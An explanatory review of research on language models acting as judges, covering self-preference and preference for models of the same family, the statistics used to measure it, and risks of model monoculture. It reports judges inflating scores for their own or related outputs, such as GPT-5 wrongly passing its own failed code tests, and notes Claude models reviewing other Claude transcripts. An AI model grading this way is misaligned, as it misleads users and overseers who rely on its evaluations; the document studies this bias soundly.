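# Language models' preference for their own model family and the risk of model monoculture

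## Judges, model families and monoculture: the terms

Companies, employers and researchers use language models to grade text, and much of that text now comes from other language models. A model used this way is called a judge model. Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants for its help desk. It gives a judge a customer's question and both assistants' answers, and the judge picks answer B. The judge's developer also made the assistant that wrote answer B, and built both from the same network. Answer B may be better, but researchers have repeatedly found judges giving extra credit to their own text, and some have found the same for text from close relatives, so the verdict alone doesn't show that it is. If the company's competitors use the same judge, their decisions will all be subject to any bias it has.

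### How a judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main judging formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. Either prompt can include a correct solution for reference. Comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring takes less computation, but it can miss fine distinctions, and the scores may shift when the judge changes.

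A judge produces its verdict by ordinary text prediction. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a researcher can use the probabilities of "A" and "B" to express its preference as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a bare choice. The order of the answers matters a lot. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers and then reversed the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Careful researchers therefore ask every question twice, once in each order.

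The use of language models as judges spread because it is cheap and usually roughly right. In 2023 tests, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call it the de facto way to evaluate model outputs. Judges also shape training data. In reward modeling, a judge's scores guide the training of another model, which then picks up the judge's preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the release) describes using Claude models to review other Claude models' transcripts for misbehavior. Employers use judges to screen applicants, and the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes research in which screening models tended to prefer résumés they had written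 themselves. An agent that compares sellers' pitches for its user is also a judge, and other agents may have written the pitches.

### Lineage, and why a brand name is a rough guide to it

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a judge, or a reward model (a network that outputs scores for training). Zheng and colleagues compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations. When asked how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated itself, while Vicuna-13B gave three sensible examples. Although the two models behave very differently, they share nearly everything they learned in pretraining.

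Lineage is a model's descent through a shared base model, shared training data, or training on another model's outputs. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can make brand names misleading. Vicuna has a base model from Meta and was trained on conversations that users had shared from OpenAI's ChatGPT, but its name refers to neither company. The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 carry the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but DeepSeek made them by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs.

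Newer models are no easier to assign to a family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material without naming those models. The card also states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ in their safeguards, so the two product names refer to one network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 describes classifiers that detect attempts at distillation, which implies that Anthropic expects outsiders to try it.

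Most experiments group models by family, meaning the models one developer releases under one name, because names are public and developers often don't disclose a model's ancestry. If a model classed as unrelated learned from the judge's outputs, the judge's preference for related models will look too small. If models in the same family were built on different base models, the family average may hide a strong preference among those that are closely related.

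### Three preferences that are easy to mix up

A judge may prefer AI text to human text, its own text to everyone else's (self-preference), or text from other models in its family to text from unrelated models (family preference). When GPT-4 picks an advertisement by GPT-4 over one by a person, the choice is equally consistent with a preference for AI text and a preference for its own text, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4 favors other models in its family.

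Self-preference was the first of these to be measured. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges that did also favored some other models. The team did not call this a bias because they had little data and saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

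Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, then judge the summaries. To detect self-preference without human ratings, they had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs of summaries, one written by each model. If the two judges agreed about quality, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries and GPT-3.5's preference for its own would add up to 1, but the sums were above 1.

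The researchers' more ambitious claim was that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, self-preference rose with recognition. They took this as evidence for the claim but acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove it. "Self" here means only that the same network wrote and judged the text; the researchers don't claim that a model has a notion of itself.

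In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the preference for AI text over human text. They gathered 109 product listings, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all human-written, and had language models write competing versions. Five kinds of model, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants, six for each dataset, were given the same choices without being told who had written each version. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written version.

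| Items | GPT-4 text: humans | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: humans | GPT-3.5 text: models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues treat human choices as the upper limit on how much good writing could justify the models' preference for machine text, and they count only the excess as bias. That assumption is reasonable, but they had only six raters per dataset, and they call the human test preliminary themselves. The product gap is so large partly because the raters leaned toward the human-written ads. The film comparison also isn't purely about style, since the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year. Still, the models chose machine text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. Some of those choices involved the model's own text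 and some involved another model's, so the study can't distinguish a preference for a model's own family from a preference for AI prose in general.

An early sign of family preference came from *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a benchmark that uses GPT-4-Turbo as a judge to rank assistants. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that this judge ranked OpenAI's GPT models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's Claude models lower.

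### Why a high score is not yet bias

Most of these numbers are hard to interpret because the favored model's answers may deserve their high scores. A strong model both writes good answers and recognizes them, so it will often prefer its own and be right. The same applies to answers from other models in its family.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with this by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check which answer is correct. They looked at cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one.

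Probably not all of that 86% is favoritism, because a model that failed a problem is a poor judge of that problem, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions the judge had got wrong and measured how often it chose its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they repeated the test with another model's equally wrong answer in place of the judge's. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B had chosen its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but the control showed that it chose them slightly less often than other models' wrong answers.

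The bias that remains after correction is smaller, but it doesn't look like noise. On a set of open-ended requests, it was about zero or below for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, then 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. On this evidence, we shouldn't expect the bias to fade as judges improve.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical evaluation from November 2026, compares how a model ranks its own answer with how a panel of outside judges ranks the same answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen still ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, a bias that a simple win rate would not show.

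In the medical study, telling judges who had written each answer lowered self-preference by about 8%. The paper concludes that judges favor their own kind of output without needing to recognize it as theirs. Other evidence suggests that the stated author does affect some models' judgments. When Panickssery and colleagues labeled the summaries with swapped author names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the text carrying their own name on one dataset, but not on the other. Anthropic gave Claude graders transcripts from a single model and varied only the stated author. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told that Claude had written them, while scores from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 changed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents and found that neither rated its own company's code more favorably.

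If affinity is the main cause, there is an obvious reason for it to extend to related models. A commenter on a forum summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* wrote that a judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the two. Two copies of one model will tend to agree, whether or not they are right. Models built from the same base model should agree somewhat less than copies do, but more than unrelated models. This is only an intuition, but an experiment can test it if self-preference is excluded. If a family average includes models judging their own output, it can look like family preference even when no model favors others in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this by never letting a judge score its own output, and formal measures of family preference also adjust for the quality of the text.

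### When everyone uses the same model

One judge's bias is a local problem, but it becomes a wider one under algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses this term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It shows that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when that algorithm is the more accurate one for each user alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to cover similar systems that share components such as training data or a base model.

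Bommasani and colleagues use the term "outcome homogenization" for the harm that occurs when the same people or items fail with every decision-maker more often than they would if the decisions were independent. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, all three reject one applicant in eight. If they all run the same screening model on the same résumés, all three reject the same half. Shared components don't guarantee this result. In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it.

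A shared exploitable preference is a preference common to many models that lets one crafted text sway them all. Zheng and colleagues found a crude example in 2023. They padded 23 answers that contained a list by inserting a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 came from different companies, so a trick that works on two models doesn't prove that they are related. To attribute the shared preference to lineage, an experiment has to show that the same text sways related models more often than equally capable unrelated ones.

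Self-preference is real in some judges but much smaller than the early figures suggested. It is still unclear how much of a judge's favoritism toward other models in its family remains when the texts are equally good, and what causes it. If thousands of agents come to run on one base model, the most important question is whether they share preferences that a single message could exploit.

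## Nine judges checked against human raters

One way to separate favoritism from quality is to have people score the same texts as the judges. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services did this in *Play Favorites* (2025) with three Claude models, two GPT models, two Llama models and two Mistral models. All nine both wrote and judged answers, so each scored its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of unrelated models.

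The team took 596 prompts from public question-answering and summarization datasets and collected one answer to each from every model, 5,364 in all. Three trained raters and all nine judges then scored each answer for completeness, conciseness, sound reasoning, correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source material. The raters' average score was the measure of quality. The judges used single-answer grading, also called absolute scoring.

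### The regression

Comparing a judge's scores directly with human scores would mistake a lenient judge for a biased one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues account for both quality and leniency by fitting one equation to all the scores:

R = α + δ + βS + γ·own + λ·relative + η + ε

R is the judge's score for an answer and S is the human score for the same answer. The other terms account for the difference between them:

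- α is a baseline common to all judges, and δ is how lenient or strict this judge is in general.
- β is how closely the judge follows the human raters. At 1, a one-point difference in human scores moves the judge's score by one point.
- γ is self-preference. "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- λ is family preference. "Relative" equals 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer. It is 0 for the judge's own answers, which keeps self-preference out of λ.
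- η adjusts for which of the six qualities the score is about, and ε is the remaining error.

Each judge has its own δ, β and γ, while each family has a single λ.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified judge that has a slope β of 0.8, a self-preference γ of 0.25 and no other adjustments. Suppose the judge and another model each write an answer that people score at 0.5. The judge gives the other model 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and itself 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

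Raw scores are misleading when the answers differ in quality. If the judge's own answer deserves 0.3 and the other model's deserves 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48. The judge looks impartial, although it still adds a bonus of 0.25 to its own answer's score. If we swap the quality levels, the scores are 0.73 and 0.24, and the gap is about twice the bonus. Family preference works the same way, with λ in place of γ.

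### GPT and Claude judges favored their relatives

GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their own family higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly for faithfulness. The two older Claude models still favored other Claude models, so a judge can apparently favor its family without favoring itself.

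These effects are small, but so are the differences between models. Most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about the size of the self-preference they measured. A bonus that size could easily change a ranking. Suppose an unrelated model should score 0.96 and one from the judge's family should score 0.95. With a bonus of 0.02, the model from the judge's family scores 0.97 and comes first. If the models' scores ran from 0.3 to 0.9 instead, the same bonus would seldom change the ranking.

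There is less evidence for some families than for others. The three Claude models allow six pairings in which one judges another, while the GPT, Llama and Mistral families allow only two each. For GPT, these are GPT-4o judging GPT-3.5 Turbo and the reverse. The GPT result has some outside support, because GPT-4 also showed family preference when the team applied the same regression to an older dataset with different human raters.

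### How far to trust the human scores

The method depends on S being a good measure of quality, and the raters' agreement looks strong by one standard and weak by another. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. These figures are compatible because most answers got high marks. Three raters who each gave top marks to a random 93% of answers would all agree about 80% of the time. Alpha was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, but about 0.15 for conciseness, sound reasoning and faithfulness.

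Noisy human scores can make a judge look biased. If an answer from the judge's own family is better and the judge notices but the raters don't, the regression counts the difference as favoritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Style poses a related problem because the equation has no term for the model that wrote the answer. If all language models rate GPT-4o's style higher than people do, GPT-3.5 Turbo will too, and the regression will count this shared preference as a family preference.

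In its best defense of the result, the team replaced the human scores with scores from language models outside the judge's family, so that a taste common to all judges would be part of those scores and not count as bias. GPT and Claude judges still favored models from their own families. The result also held when the team controlled for answer length, allowed for a curved relationship between human and judge scores, and removed the weakest models.

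The team used a lenient statistical threshold, counting an effect as significant if its 90% confidence interval excluded zero. With nine self-preference estimates and four family estimates, we'd expect about one false alarm even if no judge had any bias. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats scores as independent even though many are for the same answer. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain why the estimates for two families stayed positive under so many checks. I trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size, and only for the models of November 2024, all of which have since been superseded.

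### Newer judges on medical answers

Pombal and colleagues tested a newer set of judges on rubrics made up of yes-or-no criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The team counted false passes, in which the judge accepts an answer that fails the criterion. They divided each judge's false-pass rate for its own family by its rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio of 1.2 means the judge wrongly passes its own family 20% more often than unrelated models.

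The study used three benchmarks. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people, some of them subjective, such as the tone of a reply. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the code passes or fails. The table gives the published family ratios.

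| Judge | Medical answers (HealthBench) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.78 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
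| gpt-oss-120B | 1.10 | 1.50 | 8.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 11.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.62 |

The paper defines these ratios as excluding the judge's own outputs, but its other figures match an average that includes them. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests. That was 5.49 times its rate for gpt-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, so the rate for gpt-oss-120B must be about 7%. The rate for unrelated models was 1.9%, which makes the ratio for gpt-oss-120B alone about 3.7. The published ratio is 11.91, which is the result of averaging GPT-5's own code with its relative's.

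Removing the judge's own outputs doesn't change the overall pattern on the medical answers. GPT-5's ratio drops from 1.37 to about 1.2, Gemma 3 4B's rises slightly to about 1.25, and those of all the Llama and Claude judges stay below 1. The Claude judges, which favored other Claude models in the 2024 data, slightly disfavored them here.

A judge can distort a final score by failing good answers as well as by passing bad ones, so Pombal and colleagues also measured how far each judge's total scores departed from a reference, after adjusting for the judge's overall leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B raised the 12B model's score by 8.5 points and the 27B model's by 5.8. The two larger Gemma judges did not raise each other's scores in this way. They gave the 4B model an extra 3 to 4 points, but so did both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges, so belonging to the same family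 can't be the reason. The Gemma judges' apparent preference for Gemma models comes almost entirely from the 4B judge, which was also the study's least accurate judge of medical answers.

The GPT preference nearly disappears in the total scores too. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points but scored gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points below the reference.

No human scored these medical answers for the study. The reference was a majority vote of five AI judges, one from each family, so the study could not detect a bias that most of them shared. To check whether a judge's own family was distorting the reference, the team removed that family's vote and recalculated self-preference. The Llama judges' ratios barely changed, while GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

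### Images, diffusion models and stories

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can read images. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored all the captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers put all the judges' scores on a common scale, then looked at which judges scored a given model's captions higher than the other judges did. They didn't use human ratings to adjust for caption quality.

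This study comes closer than the others to testing lineage because it groups some models by what they were built from. Four of the 12 models use a Qwen language model, including Molmo, though its name doesn't show this. When these four judged each other, the judge favored the other model in nine of the 12 pairings. LLaVA-1.5 also favored its two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the trained component that passes image information to the language model.

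Nine favorable pairings out of 12 is suggestive, but if each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would be favorable about 7% of the time. The Qwen-based group had only the second-highest number of favorable pairings among all possible groups of four. Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers. They can't say whether overlapping training data, similar design or something else explains it.

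*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026) tested a much looser kind of relatedness than shared family. It compared ordinary models, which write one word after another, with diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once. The researchers adapted Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, replacing the human ratings with the average score from the other judges and the family term with one for models of the same type.

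Five of the six judges favored their own answers, and when the researchers fitted all six together, they estimated the preference at 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. But the judges didn't generally favor other models of their own type. DiffusionGemma marked down other diffusion models by 0.46 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked down other word-by-word models by 0.21. Generating text in the same way evidently isn't enough to make one model favor another. The study has no term for model family, so it can't show whether sharing a base model is enough.

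*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to judge writing advice from smaller models in the same three families. The Gemma judge preferred its own family's advice 3.8 percentage points more often than the other two judges did, and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, but the Qwen judge preferred its own family's advice 2.8 points less often than the other two did.

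Because these judges chose between two texts, the numbers aren't directly comparable with absolute scores. With only three judges, one judge choosing a family's text less often can also make another judge seem to favor its own family. The Qwen judge chose Llama's advice almost as often as the Llama judge did, so Llama's positive figure comes mainly from the Gemma judge choosing it less often. A later experiment had four families judge one another, which allows a better estimate from pairwise choices and a test of whether familiar text explains the preference.

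### Whether precise criteria remove the preference

All twelve family ratios were above 1 on IFEval, even though checkable instructions, such as whether a text contains a comma, leave a judge less room for favoritism than a question about helpfulness. Only three of the ratios were clearly above 1, those of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B. On code, eleven of the twelve were clearly above 1.

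The code results overstate family preference, partly because they include the judges' own outputs. Pombal and colleagues also found that strong models' failures are harder to spot, and gpt-oss-120B was the second-best programmer in the study, so it is fairer to compare it with an unrelated model that is almost as good. Their published ratios imply that GPT-5 wrongly passed about 6.9% of gpt-oss-120B's failed tests and about 6.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, a difference that leaves very little for family preference to explain. GPT-5's preference for its own code is much harder to attribute to the difficulty of spotting failures, since it remained large when the team compared failures of similar difficulty.

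More reasoning didn't reduce the family preference either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at a low, medium or high setting on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes favored its own family, and its family ratio rose from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53.

The clearest null result comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort, then graded all the answers. The table shows the average share of full marks.

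| Judge | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher. If each had favored its own, Luna would have scored Luna's answers higher. But this mainly tests self-preference, because each judge was also the only model from its family that wrote answers. Lin also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade the same answers. Their grades could test family preference in recent frontier models, since Sol is related to Luna and Opus to Sonnet. The paper gives only their average scores across all the answers, but anyone could calculate the family comparison from the public grading records.

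Lin also tested which part of the rubrics made grading reliable. Removing the detailed criteria while keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, a measure of agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Access to official answers may explain why Lin's judges showed no favoritism while many of those that Pombal and colleagues tested did. Lin's judges could usually compare an answer with the official one, whereas a judge deciding whether code will pass a test has to work out the result itself and can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the code. This explanation is a guess, because the rubric experiment did not measure favoritism.

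The best evidence here for family preference under absolute scoring is for the GPT and Claude models of 2024, because it rests on human ratings. It doesn't establish a lasting trait of either family, since newer Claude judges scored medical answers from other Claude models more harshly, and GPT-5 scored another GPT model's code much as it scored code from a comparable model outside the family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no preference in the human-rated data, and the evidence for Gemma comes mostly from one small judge. Precise criteria alone don't remove the bias, but giving the judge the correct answer might.

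## Four model families judging one another

The regression on nine judges depended on noisy human scores. *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) has judges choose between two answers and looks for bias by comparing the judges with one another instead of with people.

The four families were Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. All four date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. Each family had a large and a small judge, and the main results come from the large ones. The team took 194 requests from three public benchmarks of open-ended tasks and used one answer from each family, giving six pairs of answers per request. The four large judges compared every pair in both orders, producing 9,312 judgments. The team also tried Falcon 40B but dropped it before measuring any bias because it rated 88.5% of its comparisons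 as ties.

An answer gets 1 point if the judge picks it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejects it both times, and half a point if the two verdicts conflict. A tie counts as half a win. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. The team reports that no judge scored its own text.

### Why the obvious measure misleads

The obvious way to look for favoritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. Each comparison is worth one point, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which left 1.380 for the other three families, an average of 0.460. The difference is 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. On this measure, the Qwen judge is heavily biased and the Yi judge is fair.

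To measure a judge's favoritism, we have to compare its score for its own family with the scores other judges gave that family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, but the other three judges also rated them well, at 0.544 on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other three gave them 0.421 on average, the lowest of any family. A fair Yi judge should have scored Yi well below the other families, but this one scored it level with them. Both judges favored their own family by 0.076.

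| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Difference within one judge | Support from the other judges | Difference between judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

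A little algebra shows where the error comes from. We can write a judge's support for a family as

P = 0.5 + b + g

Here b is how far above or below average the four judges together rate the family's answers, and g is whatever is specific to this pairing of judge and family. The b values of the four families add up to zero. The g values add up to zero for each judge across the families it scores, and for each family across the judges that score it.

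- Within one judge, the judge's own family gets 0.5 + b + g, and the other three average 0.5 − (b + g)/3. The difference is 4/3 × (b + g), which includes quality.
- Between judges, the family's own judge gives 0.5 + b + g, and the other three judges average 0.5 + b − g/3. The difference is 4/3 × g, and quality has dropped out.

For Qwen, the first measure is 0.160, the sum of a quality part of 0.084 and the remaining 0.076. For Yi, the quality part is −0.080, so adding the same 0.076 gives −0.004. Across the four families, the difference within one judge correlated at 0.95 with the overall strength of the answers, so it mostly measured quality.

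The difference between judges, which the team calls a lift, slightly overstates how much a judge favors its own family. When a Qwen answer faces a Llama answer, one of the three "other" judges is a Llama model, which favors the Llama answer. If every judge added 5 points out of 100 for its own family in each comparison, the measured lift would be 6.7 points, which is the average the team found.

Relying on a rival judge for comparison can also make a model look biased toward itself when it isn't. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge their answers against each other. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while three outside models gave them 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so a comparison with Llama alone would have made Qwen seem to favor itself. The four-family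 panel is less exposed to this problem because two of the four judges in every comparison are related to neither candidate.

### How well the lift holds up

The overall lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The lifts for single families range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and each is statistically significant. The team also analyzed the data in 72 other ways, all of which gave a positive lift, from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The lift seems reliably positive for these models, but its size depends on choices such as which requests to include. Removing the Qwen judge cuts the lift to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge raises it slightly. Qwen judges don't always favor their own family, since the one that Stahl and colleagues used favored Qwen's writing advice less than the other judges did.

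The team also checked the result against human judgments. Two researchers with graduate training in language technology labeled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, and they agreed on 266. Using the 248 of these with complete data, the team fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support for a candidate from whether the two are related. The odds of support were about 45% higher when they were related (coefficient 0.370). The coefficient rose slightly, to 0.382, when the team added the human verdict as a measure of quality.

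This check is easier to pass than it looks. All four judges read the same 248 pairs, so the human verdict on a pair is the same for every judge and can't explain why one judge favors an answer more than another does. A more informative check would test whether a judge's extra votes for models in its own family went to the answers that people preferred. The team could use the labels to test this, but it reports no such comparison.

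The main run used compressed models, which store their internal numbers at low precision. To rule out compression as the cause of the lift, the team had uncompressed versions of the small judges reread the answers to about a third of the requests. The lift in this rerun was 6.6 points. It was positive for all four families, although with so few requests it was not clearly above zero for Qwen or Llama.

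The small judges in this replication read the same answers as the large ones had. If one model from each family's pair wrote all of that family's answers, then either the large judges or the small judges were scoring their own text, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. The team doesn't specify which size wrote the answers. But the large judges showed a lift of 6.7 points, and the small ones showed 4.6 when compressed and 6.6 when uncompressed, so there is a lift whichever judges were reading only their relatives' work.

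The medical evaluation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared eight recent models as judges, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Taken together, the two judges from a family ranked the family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

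The medical team considers the family result inconclusive because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But the two averages together can separate a model's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's. If siblings had been neutral, averaging the two judges would have cut the effect to about 0.6 places. It didn't shrink, so the siblings must have favored each other's answers too. Solving for both effects, models ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and their siblings' answers about 1.2 places higher.

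That is a large family preference for recent models, but it is an average over four families. The two GPT judges favored their own answers by 2.9 and 2.2 places, far more than the other judges did, and may also account for much of the sibling effect. The team hadn't finished its physician review, so there are no human ratings to show whether judges from the same family overrated the siblings' answers or the other judges underrated them.

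Another recent comparison found no clear pattern. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score explanations of how small parts of a neural network work. On one measure, each judge scored its own family's explanations slightly higher than the other judge did. On the other measure, the GPT judge gave GPT's explanations 0.48, while the Gemini judge, which generally gave higher scores, gave them 0.58.

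### Order effects and the makeup of the panel

The judges in the four-family panel were not very consistent. They changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two answers was reversed. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Random wavering can't produce a contradiction rate above 50%. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p on each reading, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q contradicts itself with probability q² + (1 − q)², which can reach 1. Gemma's rate fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

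Judging each pair in both orders keeps position bias from looking like favoritism, because both answers get half a point when the verdicts conflict. But this also discards any family preference the judge had in those pairs. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. We shouldn't treat that as the true size of the bias, because those pairs aren't typical and more of them come from consistent judges such as Qwen. But it suggests that the overall lift of 6.7 points is an average of many pairs with no measurable preference and a smaller number with a strong one.

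The choice of judges often decided which answer won. Switching from a balanced panel of all four families to panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes. Family preference is probably not the only reason, since any change of judges also changes how much the panel's decisions depend on the order of the answers. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using Gemma alone changed 58.3%, probably mostly because it tends to pick the first answer.

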